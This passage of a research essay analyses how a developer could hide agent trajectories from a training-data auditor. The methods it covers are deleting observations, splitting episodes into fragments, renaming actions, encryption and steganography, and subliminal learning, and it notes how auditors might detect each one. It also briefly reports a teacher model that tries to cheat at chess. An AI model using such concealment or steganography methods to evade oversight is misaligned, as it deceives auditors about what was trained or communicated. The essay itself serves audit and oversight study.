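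$$\bar{p}(a_t \mid b_t) = \sum_{o_{<t}} p(o_{<t} \mid b_t)\, p(a_t \mid b_t, o_{<t})$$

More data doesn't solve the problem, since it only makes the estimate of the average more accurate. Deleting the observations raises the lowest loss the model can reach on action $a_t$ by the conditional mutual information $I(a_t; o_{<t} \mid b_t)$, which measures how much the observations reveal about the action beyond what the remaining text reveals. If the agent would have done the same thing whatever the environment returned, this quantity is zero and deletion doesn't raise the loss. An agent would probably run the failing test whatever the date parser looked like. But its edit depends on the error message, and its decision to submit depends on the test having passed.

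Suppose an episode contains ten decisions like the edit. Each has two options, and an unseen response determines which is right. The likelier response occurs 70% of the time, independently of the others, and a single wrong choice ruins the episode. An agent that reads the responses can get all ten decisions right. The best blind policy picks the likelier option every time, and the share of episodes it completes is:

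$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

That is about 3%. A model that reproduces the average exactly does worse, because it picks the less likely option 30% of the time. It chooses correctly with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ and completes about 0.4% of episodes.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the more likely response occurs 95% of the time, the best blind policy completes about 60% of episodes. If the rate stays at the original 70% but there are three decisions instead of ten, it completes 34%. Real agents can also notice a mistake and go back.

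More importantly, the deployed agent still receives the environment's responses, and a model that has read a great deal of ordinary text already knows something about error messages. The calculation is about how little the remaining data can teach about handling these responses, not how badly the agent would perform.

Deleting the environment's responses could also teach the model to treat its own guesses as facts. In the original trajectories, the agent's edits were often right because it had read the error messages first. With those messages gone, the model trains on one confident edit after another without the information behind them.

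### What the agent's remarks give back

Many agents write notes as they work. The agent software in both terminal studies prompts the model to begin each turn with an analysis of the current state. In one episode that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the agent starts a virtual machine and the terminal returns the process number 2694. The agent's next analysis repeats the number and adds that the log file is empty. In another episode, the agent notes that a command failed because an editor was missing. If a developer deleted the terminal output, these notes would still contain much of its information.

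If a note contains everything in the observations that mattered to the decision, the model can learn the original policy for the action that follows. In the date-parsing episode, "The test expected 3 April, so this project puts the day first" would be enough. But the model also has to predict the note without having seen the error, so it learns to report results it never received. A developer could avoid this by masking the notes from the loss, but an auditor could still read them in the text.

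No published experiment seems to simply remove the observations and train an agent on the rest. The closest is a control in the appendix to *Don't Mask the Environment*. The researchers replaced the observations with unrelated production logs of matching length and format, then trained Qwen3-8B without a mask. The model solved 7.9% of tasks on a single attempt, the same as when it trained on the real observations, and up from 2.7% before training.

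The paper's description suggests that the logs also replaced the real output in the histories the model read. If so, the model learned to act from trajectories with no usable observations, without a measurable loss in performance. The written analyses are a likely reason, although the researchers did not repeat the experiment without them. They also tested this model only four times on each task and did not train it with reinforcement learning, so they could have missed a modest loss.

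This result makes deletion look more promising as a disguise than the ten-decision example does, but it probably depends on text that would reveal the disguise. An auditor who finds pages of notes about process numbers, empty logs and failed commands can work out that something was returning results. Cutting the notes leaves a list of commands that might pass for an ordinary script, but then the model learns the average again.

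Even without the environment's responses, the commands can contain traces of the interaction. In the virtual-machine episode, the agent tried twelve different launch commands before the final one. Each time, it stopped the previous attempt and varied the memory or other settings, producing a sequence that nobody would write as a script.

A developer could also rewrite the agent's turns so that they no longer depend on missing information. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a study of models that plan for robots, addressed a version of this problem that didn't involve disguise. Some of the teacher's responses relied on memory that the student could not see. When the researchers excluded those responses from the loss, the student's success rate on a robotics benchmark rose from 18.1% to 55.2%. When they had the responses rewritten and kept the versions that a judge accepted, the rate reached 64.6%.

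Rewriting also produced more training examples, but the student trained on the rewritten data was still ahead after a similar number of updates, by 60.2% to 55.2%. So repairing a record that refers to something the learner lacks can be worthwhile. Here, however, the teacher's memory was missing, and an episode without any environment responses would need much more rewriting to make sense.

### Inventing the responses

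An invented response can teach something only if the agent's next action fits it. In another control, Zhang and colleagues paired actions with observations from other trajectories. Qwen3-8B's single-attempt score fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. After an error, the resulting agent repeated the identical command 75.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the model trained on matched observations. It had apparently learned to ignore terminal output when choosing its next action. The production logs did less harm, perhaps because the model could distinguish them from real terminal output and learned to ignore only the logs.

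Reinforcement learning after an audit might repair some of this damage. It reduced exact repetition after errors to under 1% in the models that went through it, but these did not include the model trained on shuffled observations.

Agents can learn very well from responses that do fit, even if they are fictional. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and o4-mini write whole trajectories, including the tools' responses, without running any tools. Each prompt contained an existing trajectory as an example, the available tools and the rules to follow. The researchers also give an example in which a simulator has no record for a customer, so it makes up an address, a date of birth and a membership level. An agent learning to check a customer's details before changing a booking needs a record that agrees with the rest of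 the conversation, but the customer doesn't have to be real.

From about 5,000 existing trajectories, the researchers generated 90,000 new ones. Training on these raised Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-Bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service, from 23.8% to 49.3%, while training on the originals alone raised it to 35.7%. Quantity explains only part of the advantage. When the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model on equal numbers of original and generated trajectories, the generated ones did about as well on two other groups of tests and better on τ²-Bench. However, the originals came from tasks much like those in the tests, and the trajectories generated from them therefore contained much information about the real environments. Li and colleagues also warn that simulated responses may differ systematically from real ones.

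In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) gave a model only descriptions of tools and had it write a sequence of calls, then a user request that would lead to those calls, and finally the results. Training on 5,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a test of tool use, from 9.3% to 35.5%.

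The model's score on a set of retail tasks rose from 6.1% to 14.7%, but its score on airline tasks fell from 26.0% to 23.0%. That fall should not be attributed to the invented responses, because every other fine-tuned model in the comparison, including one trained on trajectories from live tools, lost more on the airline tasks.

Simulated errors and their corrections also helped. In a smaller version of the experiment, leaving them out lowered the BFCL score from 28.5% to 23.8%, a larger drop than from removing either of the other two components tested. This fits the idea that agents learn a lot from responses that force them to change course, though the experiment removed the errors and corrections together. Crouse and colleagues still expect their method to do worse than training in a real environment, where one is available, on complex tasks that require knowing a system's state.

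Programming is a harder case than customer service because a test result depends on what the code does, while a fictional customer record only has to be consistent. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) warns that trajectories written entirely by a model may contain extensive hallucinations. Its method also has a model invent the tool calls and their results, but limits this problem by making every episode end with a real code repository.

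Replacement is a weak disguise because the invented trajectories in these studies still consist of tool calls followed by results, which an auditor would immediately recognise as trajectories. It does hide any link to a particular run of a real agent, and the lack of such a link might not arouse suspicion, because simulated data is common. *Agent Seer* (2026) sorts earlier work on synthetic agent data into three groups, which rely on live tools, simulated tools or specifications alone, and calls the last approach emerging. Tencent openly used 200 billion tokens of trajectory data to train its small model *Youtu-LLM* (2025), some of it from dialogues in which one model played the user and another the assistant.

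To hide that an agent was involved at all, a developer would have to rewrite the whole episode so that the responses no longer looked like tool results. An auditor can also check for invented responses. If the commands involve public software, the auditor can run some of them and compare the results. File contents that change for no reason, or error messages that the program never produces, would suggest that someone invented the responses.

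## Splitting episodes across separate samples

A developer could split an episode into steps without changing any action or response, and store each step as a separate training sample among millions of others. No single sample would then have to show an agent working through a task. How much a model still learns depends mainly on how much of the earlier episode each sample includes.

### Samples that keep the history

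Suppose the developer turns a trajectory of $T$ steps into $T$ samples. Each contains the full history $h_t$ followed by the action $a_t$, with a loss mask over the history. The loss, added up over all the samples, is:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The losses on the split samples add up to the loss on the whole trajectory with its observations masked. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats each of the agent's turns, together with everything before it, as one training sample, but trains on all the turns of a trajectory at once because that is faster. Shuffling the samples may slightly change the course of training, but it doesn't change what there is to learn.

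This is nearly useless as a disguise, because the last sample contains the whole episode up to the final action and the others repeat its opening, so an auditor can easily link them. The repetition also adds a lot of text. If every step adds the same number of tokens, splitting a $T$-step episode multiplies the amount of text by $(T+1)/2$, which is 25.5 for fifty steps. In mid-training without a mask, the model would also train on the first action of a six-step episode six times and on the last action only once.

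Some developers split trajectories for an honest reason, which is that the episodes are too long for a model to read in one go. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, a job that can take hundreds of turns. They cut thousands of trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet into overlapping stretches, and began each stretch with the same prefix, which held the task and the part of the episode where the agent read the paper. If $q$ is that prefix and stretch $i$ covers $L$ steps starting at step $t_i$, the loss is:

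$$-\sum_{i} \sum_{t=t_i}^{t_i+L-1} \log p(a_t \mid q, o_{t_i-1}, a_{t_i}, o_{t_i}, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The stretch containing a late action includes the task and the recent steps but omits the middle of the episode. Training on these stretches raised the model's average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such reproductions, from 38.63 to 55.92, and its average number of turns from 115 to 733. The comparison model had general fine-tuning but none of this data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much splitting reduces the usefulness of trajectories. It does show that they can remain very useful for training with much of their history missing. Each stretch is still recognizable as part of a trajectory, so a developer who wanted to hide that would have to cut much smaller pieces.

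### Samples that drop the history

The date-parsing episode could yield samples like these:

| Skill | What the model reads | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the file | A report of the failing test and three file names | The name of the date parser |
| Writing the edit | The parser's code and the error message | Code that puts the day first |
| Checking the result | The edited parser and the name of the test | The command that runs the test |

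Each sample could pass for an ordinary programming exercise. If $c_t$, the part of the history $h_t$ that stays in the sample, contains everything that matters to the choice of action, then $p(a_t \mid c_t) = p(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the model can learn that step as well as it could from the full trajectory. The parser's code and the error message are enough to explain the edit. Splitting can therefore preserve the connection between an observation and the next action, whereas deleting observations usually destroys it.

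Splitting an episode across samples loses the connections between distant steps. Suppose an early observation takes one of two values equally often, and the right action ten steps later depends on that value. If no sample contains both the observation and the action, the data shows only that each value and each action occurs half the time. Those frequencies are the same whether the action always matches the observation, always goes against it or is unrelated to it, so more samples of the same kind can't settle which is true. The model also gets little practice in deciding which skill to use next, because that choice has already been made in each sample.

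In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that answers questions by querying a structured database. They used complete trajectories rather than splitting them into separate samples. They argue that keeping the full history with every step would have wasted computing power, and that keeping only a short window risked severing long-term dependencies. They didn't test the alternatives.

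*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the damage. The researchers shortened the trajectories of an agent that searches for answers to questions about images, using GPT-5.4 to map which rounds produced something that a later round used. Removing only the dead-end rounds raised the trained model's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 48.35% to 50.04%. A cruder method, in which a model marked rounds as redundant without such a map, lowered it to 44.32%, slightly below the 44.68% the model had scored before any fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this drop to samples that still cite facts from deleted rounds, which they say teach the model to invent sources. The cruder method also cut more material, so broken dependencies may not account for the whole drop. Still, a developer who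 splits episodes carelessly would produce many samples with the same defect.

Less context may sometimes be better. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reads its full working with a recursive model that solves each subtask in an isolated context. Isolation makes little difference on problems like those in training, but on unfamiliar ones the model with the full working can fail because it has learned to rely on text outside the current subtask, and that text has changed. An agent trained on well-chosen fragments might avoid some bad habits of this kind. However, the recursive model also works in isolated contexts when it is in use, whereas most agents have to act with a long, cluttered history in context.

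### Kimi-Dev

The best evidence on how capable a model can become by learning skills separately comes from Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter programming model from Moonshot AI. Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Kimi-Dev*, 2025) first trained it for a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software chooses each step and the model answers one request at a time. In one request, the model gets a bug report and a project's file structure and has to identify which files need changing. In another, it gets the contents of those files and has to write the fix. Two similar requests cover writing tests.

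After mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, Kimi-Dev was fine-tuned on worked reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning on code edits. The researchers fine-tuned it on openly agentic trajectories only after these stages, using 5,016 that another group had published. Working as an agent, it solved 48.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with one attempt at each. The base model was Qwen2.5, from 2024, so this score is useful for comparing training methods but not for judging how good agents are now.

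For anyone worried about disguise, the more important result is how few trajectories the prepared model needed. The researchers gave it and the raw Qwen model increasing amounts of the same agent data. The raw model reached its best score with $1.5 \times 2^{28}$ tokens, or about 403 million, which was the full set. The prepared model matched that score with $2^{23}$ tokens, about 8.4 million, from just 100 trajectories:

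$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 48$$

This 48-fold saving counts only the openly agentic data and ignores the enormous amount of preparation. The preparation also included a good deal besides single-turn subtasks, as the approximate contents of the mid-training data show:

| Mid-training data | Tokens | Times repeated | Tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn subtasks made from finished code changes | 50 billion | 1 | 50 billion |
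| Programmers' commits, in order, with their messages | 20 billion | 1 | 20 billion |
| Synthetic reasoning about which files to change | 10 billion | 4 | 40 billion |
| Simulated agent episodes | 10 billion | 4 | 40 billion |

In the simulated episodes, a model used tools to open and search files but couldn't run code. The researchers then converted programmers' commits into further reasoning and actions, and sometimes had the agent open a wrong file and realise that it didn't need changing. Kimi-Dev trained on the observations in these episodes as well as the actions. More than a quarter of its mid-training was therefore text that any auditor would recognise as agent trajectories, and over half was synthetic.

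So the 48-fold saving can't be credited to fragments alone. The later stages of preparation don't seem to explain it either, because a version that had only the mid-training caught up with the others after 200 trajectories. The head start comes largely from the mid-training, which included the simulated episodes. Separating the effect of the fragments from that of the episodes would require repeating the mid-training without the episodes, which Yang and colleagues don't report doing.

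Another of their analyses gives some idea of which skills improved. They used a model to find the point in each agent episode where the agent had finished its first fix but not yet tested it. They then compared the number of correct solutions at that point with the number at the end, over three runs of the benchmark. Both the raw and the prepared model had already trained on all 5,016 trajectories.

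| Starting model | Correct at the first fix | Gained afterwards | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen | 484 | 94 | 578 |
| Fully prepared Kimi-Dev | 605 | 113 | 718 |

Of the 140 extra successes, 121 came from better first fixes, and writing a fix is what the single-turn subtasks teach. Responding to what happened after the first fix, which is more central to acting as an agent, improved much less. The measure of this second skill is rough because it mixes revising the fix with writing new tests, but the pattern is what one would expect if separate exercises mainly teach separate skills.

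The researchers made all the single-turn subtasks from code changes that programmers published on GitHub, not from agent trajectories. A developer might therefore get much of the same benefit without having any trajectories to hide.

### Keeping each code change together

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) criticises Kimi-Dev's method for teaching skills in isolation. Its researchers also used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, but kept the parts of each one in a single sample. A typical sample contains the problem description, the full contents of the relevant files and the edits in the order the programmers made them. A model added a summary and rewrote uninformative commit messages. The result is structured like an episode, but no agent carried it out. The samples contain no fruitless searches, because the researchers identified the relevant files from the finished change.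 They also contain no test results for the programmer to react to.

They produced 68.6 billion tokens of these reconstructions. They also recorded about 74,000 trajectories, totaling 3.1 billion tokens, in which an agent worked in real software environments and received real test results. Only about a quarter of these trajectories ended with all tests passing.

The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning after the mid-training. The weak version used the public trajectories that Kimi-Dev had used, and the strong version used their own 18,500 successful ones. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by models based on Qwen2.5-72B:

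| Preparation | After weak fine-tuning | After strong fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Kimi-Dev's mid-training | About 46.0 | Not tested |
| Kimi-Dev's full preparation | 48.6 | 56.2 |
| Reconstructed pull requests | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Reconstructed pull requests and executed trajectories | Not tested | 58.5 |

With weak fine-tuning, the reconstructions raised the score by 8.4 points, about as much as Kimi-Dev's mid-training did, with less than half as many tokens and no simulated agent episodes. Keeping the context together may well make each token more useful, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, including the programming languages they cover. The 46.0 was also read off a chart in the Kimi-Dev paper.

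The comparison is more useful as evidence that reconstructed pull requests can provide much of the preparation a model needs to act as an agent, even though they never recorded one.

The reconstructed pull requests contained a lot that was useful to an agent, but a model could use it only if it had also seen agents at work. In a separate test, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and used the mid-trained models directly as agents. They report that this worked only if the mid-training had included executed trajectories. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on those trajectories alone solved 47.1% of the problems, and adding 41.9 billion tokens of reconstructed Python pull requests raised this to 54.8%.

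### Latent skill and activation

How much latent skill is worth can depend on the activation that follows. If $S_1(n)$ and $S_0(n)$ are the scores of the prepared and unprepared models after the same activation on $n$ trajectories, the preparation contributed:

$$\Delta(n) = S_1(n) - S_0(n)$$

In the daVinci-Dev experiments, $\Delta$ was 8.4 points with weak fine-tuning and 1.6 with strong. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it fell from 4.7 points to 1.1. Kimi-Dev's full preparation added about 10 points with weak fine-tuning and no measurable gain with strong. The unprepared model caught up once it had enough good trajectories to learn from, but the strong set was both larger and from a different source, so it isn't clear whether quantity or quality made the difference.

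This doesn't always happen. AgentFounder's mid-training, for example, helped about equally with each of three fine-tuning sets. But where it does happen, it weakens the motive for disguise, because a developer who can train openly on tens of thousands of trajectories after the audit gains little by hiding others in the earlier data. Disguised data is most useful to a developer who must keep the open stage small, perhaps because someone will also inspect that stage or because good trajectories are hard to get.

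The Kimi-Dev result suggests that the open stage can be very small. A developer could easily collect a hundred trajectories after an audit, and an auditor could easily overlook that many if they were already in the training data. However, a model that needs unusually few trajectories to become an agent has probably had some preparation, so an auditor can treat this as a warning sign.

Activation by reinforcement learning may depend more heavily on what the earlier data contained. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied this with a small Qwen model and an invented kind of arithmetic. Forward problems required carrying out a series of operations, and backward problems required working back from the result to an unknown starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward reasoning, one on backward reasoning and one on a mixture. All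 three then solved about 80% of short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the mixed version passed 95%.

The mixed model had learned which method suited which problem. The others each had only one method, and the researchers saw no new ones emerge. Arithmetic is very different from running an agent, but the experiment suggests that testing a model only before activation can be misleading, because three models with the same score turned out to have very different potential. It also suggests that if fragments never show an agent revising its work after a failed test, reinforcement learning might not teach a model to do so. That is far from certain, since larger models have already been trained on many accounts of people revising their work this way.

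Mastering two skills separately also doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on the individual skills, but almost always failed to carry the improvement over to problems that required both. They did better when the two skills were closely related and had enough training together. A developer who hides agent data in fragments faces the same difficulty, and the model would encounter the skills together during activation.

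### Whether models can reassemble the pieces

A model might also work out for itself how scattered pieces fit together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that this is possible in simple cases. In one of its five tasks, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far a place called "City 50337" was from known cities. Together, the statements implied that the place was Paris, though no single one identified it. Across five hidden cities, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average when asked directly, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning.

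In another task, models saw only the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions, each labelled with a random string of letters, and could often write down the definition afterwards. They were much worse at combining the functions they had inferred, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one to the result of another. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the two were compared, but the researchers called the ability unreliable and doubted that models of the time would show it in realistic, more complicated settings.

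Those tasks were also easier than learning from trajectory fragments would be. Every statement about Paris used the same label, and each city had about 5,000 statements. An agent's episode happens only once, and a developer who wanted to hide it would remove the labels that tie its pieces together. But the model only needs to learn the general habits that recur across episodes, such as looking before editing and checking afterwards. It doesn't need to reconstruct any particular episode, or remember details such as one project putting the day before the month.

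Later work suggests that models can pick up general habits from narrow data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several cases, including a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved in other ways as if it were living in the 19th century. Training on thousands of fragments that each show an agent checking its work might make a model more inclined to do the same. When to check in the middle of a long task is harder to learn from fragments, because it depends on the order of events.

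Results on chaining separate facts are less encouraging. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they had some success if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if they already knew one of the facts from pre-training. In the second case they were right about 20% of the time.

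*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews other studies, which also generally found that models can draw conclusions from a single statement in their training data but struggle to chain several. More varied data can help with simple relations. In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3-8B new symbols through separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether one symbol was smaller than another. When the training questions contained only the facts needed to deduce the answers, the model got 45% of the test questions right, which is worse than guessing. Adding questions that illustrated other properties of the relation raised this to 65%. The researchers trained only the model's representations of the new symbols, so ordinary training might do better.

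Agents have an advantage over the models in these tests. They usually write out their reasoning, and their history contains most of the facts they need, so they rarely have to connect two memorised facts internally. However, the models that Balesni and colleagues tested had help with combining facts. They learned the individual facts from separate samples, but they also saw worked two-step answers about other invented people.

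A model may also connect the pieces wrongly. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the mechanism that lets a model draw correct conclusions from new facts also produces false ones, because it associates things that occur together whether or not one causes the other. In a full trajectory, later steps can correct a mistaken impression, as the error message does in the date-parsing episode. A fragment that ends before the test runs contains no correction. A developer can reduce this risk by putting more of the episode in each sample, but this also makes the sample look more like a trajectory.

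## Private encodings and hidden signals in text

An auditor who gathered all the fragments of a split episode could still read them. With a private encoding, the developer keeps the episode whole but encodes it so that only someone with the key (whatever undoes the encoding) can read it. The developer could invent its own names for the agent's actions, scramble the text into gibberish, or use steganography, which hides a message inside text that reads normally.

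Any of these can carry a complete trajectory, which someone with the key could recover word for word. But training makes a model better at predicting the next token of the text in its encoded form. The text therefore teaches agentic skill only if the model can find the patterns in it and something also connects the encoding to actions the model can take.

### Invented names for actions

Suppose the developer swaps each action name in the date-parsing episode for a made-up word, so that running a test becomes "velk" and editing a file becomes "dorn", but leaves the observations alone. The model can learn that "dorn" follows the error message as easily as it could learn that an edit does. If $\sigma$ is the renaming, and no two actions share a new name, then:

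$$p(\sigma(a_t) \mid \sigma(h_t)) = p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The encoded text preserves the whole policy, but it names actions with code words such as "dorn", which no agent software has as a command. The model still has to learn which real action each word stands for. With six actions there are $6! = 720$ ways to match them up, so the model needs less than 10 bits of additional information. A short glossary or a few episodes that use both sets of names would teach the mapping, but either would leave something in the training data for an auditor to find.

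A developer could delay this lesson until activation, but it is unclear how well that would work, because Gu and colleagues' renaming tests suggest that a trained habit can stay attached to the old word.

Invented names are a weak disguise because the observations reveal what they mean. If a list of passed and failed tests always follows "velk", an auditor can work out what the word means from the same evidence the model uses. Real commands also contain file names, options and code, so a developer who wanted to hide the commands would have to encode nearly everything.

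### Scrambled text

Whether a model can learn from text that is in code throughout depends on how hard the code is to undo. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a way to measure this. They consider every program that could assign probabilities to a dataset $X$ within a time limit, and pick the program $P$ that minimises:

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

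The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. At the minimum, the first term measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, which the researchers call epiplexity. The second measures what looks random to that learner.

If a short, fast program can decode the text, encoding it raises this total by at most about the length of that program, provided the learner has the extra time to run it. In principle, a learner can therefore still recover the lesson after a developer replaces every word with a fixed substitute, and so can an auditor, by looking for the same short program.

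Strong encryption is a different matter. One of the paper's theorems concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a random key of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. For an efficient learner without the key, the structure $S$ and the apparent randomness $H$ satisfy:

$$S \le c + n\varepsilon, \qquad H > n - 2 - n\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the tiny advantage an efficient test might have over guessing. Suppose a generator expands a 256-bit key into a million bits. Anyone with the key and the generator can reproduce the string. To a learner without the key, the string contains nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure.

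The theorem covers the generator's output, but its conclusion extends to encrypted prose because properly encrypted text also looks random to anyone without the key. The conclusion depends on the standard assumption that secure generators exist, and on the key being absent from everything the model trains on. Under those conditions, a model learns almost nothing from encrypted trajectories, even though they contain all the original information.

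Putting the decryption key in the training data would also give it to the auditor, and the model would still have to learn to decrypt the text. A model could more plausibly learn a weak cipher from matching pairs of coded and plain text. But those pairs would reveal the cipher to an auditor just as a glossary would, and even basic statistical screening can detect gibberish.

### Messages hidden in ordinary text

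A developer might turn to steganography to get past that screening. The theory compares two probability distributions, $P_c$ for ordinary cover text and $P_s$ for text with something hidden in it. The detector's job is to decide which of the two a text came from. Cachin, whose definition *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) applies to text from language models, measured the security of a scheme by the relative entropy between them:

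$$D(P_c \,\|\, P_s) = \sum_x P_c(x) \log_2 \frac{P_c(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

This number limits every possible detector. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary texts that a detector wrongly flags, and $\beta$ the share of altered texts that it misses. A detector boils each text down to a yes or a no, and no such processing can increase relative entropy, so:

$$\alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha) \log_2 \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le D(P_c \,\|\, P_s)$$

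If a detector never flags ordinary text, $\alpha$ is 0 and the inequality reduces to $\beta \ge 2^{-D}$. When $D$ is 0.1 bits, the detector misses at least 93% of the altered texts.

When $D$ is zero, the distributions of altered and ordinary text are identical, so any possible test based only on the text flags both equally often. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that perfect hiding is possible when the cover comes from a finite-memory source, where each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The hidden message must also look like random noise. The paper also shows that some assumptions about the source are unavoidable.

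The exact distribution of human writing is unknown, so a developer can't be sure of matching it. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) likewise says that every practical scheme for hiding messages in digital media is imperfect, because nobody has an exact statistical model of the media. Text generated by a language model is better for hiding messages because the developer can calculate the probability of every token.

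Small imperfections add up across documents, because the total relative entropy over $n$ independent documents is $nD$. If $D$ is 0.001 bits per document, a detector that never raises a false alarm will miss at least 99.9% of altered documents when it judges them one at a time. Over 10,000 documents the total is 10 bits, and the lower limit on the miss rate for the whole collection falls to about 0.1%. If the detector may raise false alarms at some small fixed rate, the best detector's miss rate does fall exponentially at about this pace. But building that detector requires knowing the distributions of both ordinary and altered documents, and an auditor will have only an estimate of the first and may know nothing about the second.

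The square-root law follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a developer replaces a small share $\gamma$ of $n$ documents with altered ones, of a kind that sometimes occurs in ordinary text. The relative entropy per document is then roughly proportional to $\gamma^2$, say $b\gamma^2$. Keeping the total below a limit $\delta$ requires:

$$n b \gamma^2 \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\gamma \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta n}{b}}$$

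To stay hidden, the number of altered documents, $n\gamma$, can grow only with the square root of the corpus size. If 1,000 altered documents can safely be hidden in a corpus of a million, about 10,000 can be hidden in a corpus of 100 million, and their share drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. The same limit would apply to prose retellings that a developer mixes into a corpus, since genuine tutorials sometimes look like them.

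Auditors can't rely too heavily on the square-root law, though. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that its proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions, and that in other models the hidden content can grow in direct proportion to the cover. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender with write access to the cover text can achieve this proportional growth. A developer who generates a synthetic corpus has that access. The square-root limit is more relevant to someone who slips altered documents into a corpus whose statistics they can't control.

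### What a hidden message can teach

Text that hides agent trajectories perfectly has the same distribution as ordinary text. If nothing else about the training differs, models trained on it will also have the same distribution as models trained on ordinary text, so on average they will be no better as agents. Conversely, if a corpus reliably produced better agents, an auditor could detect this by repeating the training and measuring the models' scores.

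The developer could use the key to extract the trajectories before training. The model would then train on ordinary trajectories. The declared corpus would only be where the developer stored them, so the disguise would amount to a false declaration of what the model was trained on.

A developer could also evade an audit because the result of training depends on more than the text. The developer may have something the auditor lacks, such as the loss mask or the exact starting model, and research on subliminal learning shows that this can matter.

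### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design and largely follows it. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They keep only answers made up entirely of numbers in the right format, fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of them, and ask it for its favourite animal. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats.

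In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when the student's standard opening instructions were missing at test time. The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Mid-training normally trains all of them, so the effect is unlikely to work there.

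*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how this happens. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal state. Telling the teacher to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding such a vector. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that learns to imitate those numbers ends up with a similar vector. The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, because other models represent cats differently. The student did not pick up instructions that no steering vector could approximate.

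If the effect went no further than that, agentic skill would be a poor candidate for it, since knowing what to do after each of many possible observations is unlikely to reduce to a push in one direction. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested how much further the effect goes. Along with the teacher's text, some of their students received the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which are much more informative than the single token it wrote.

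| What the researchers tried to pass on | Teacher | Student trained on probabilities | Student trained on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network (share of variance explained) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 95.2% | – | 59.8% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% at its peak |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | – |

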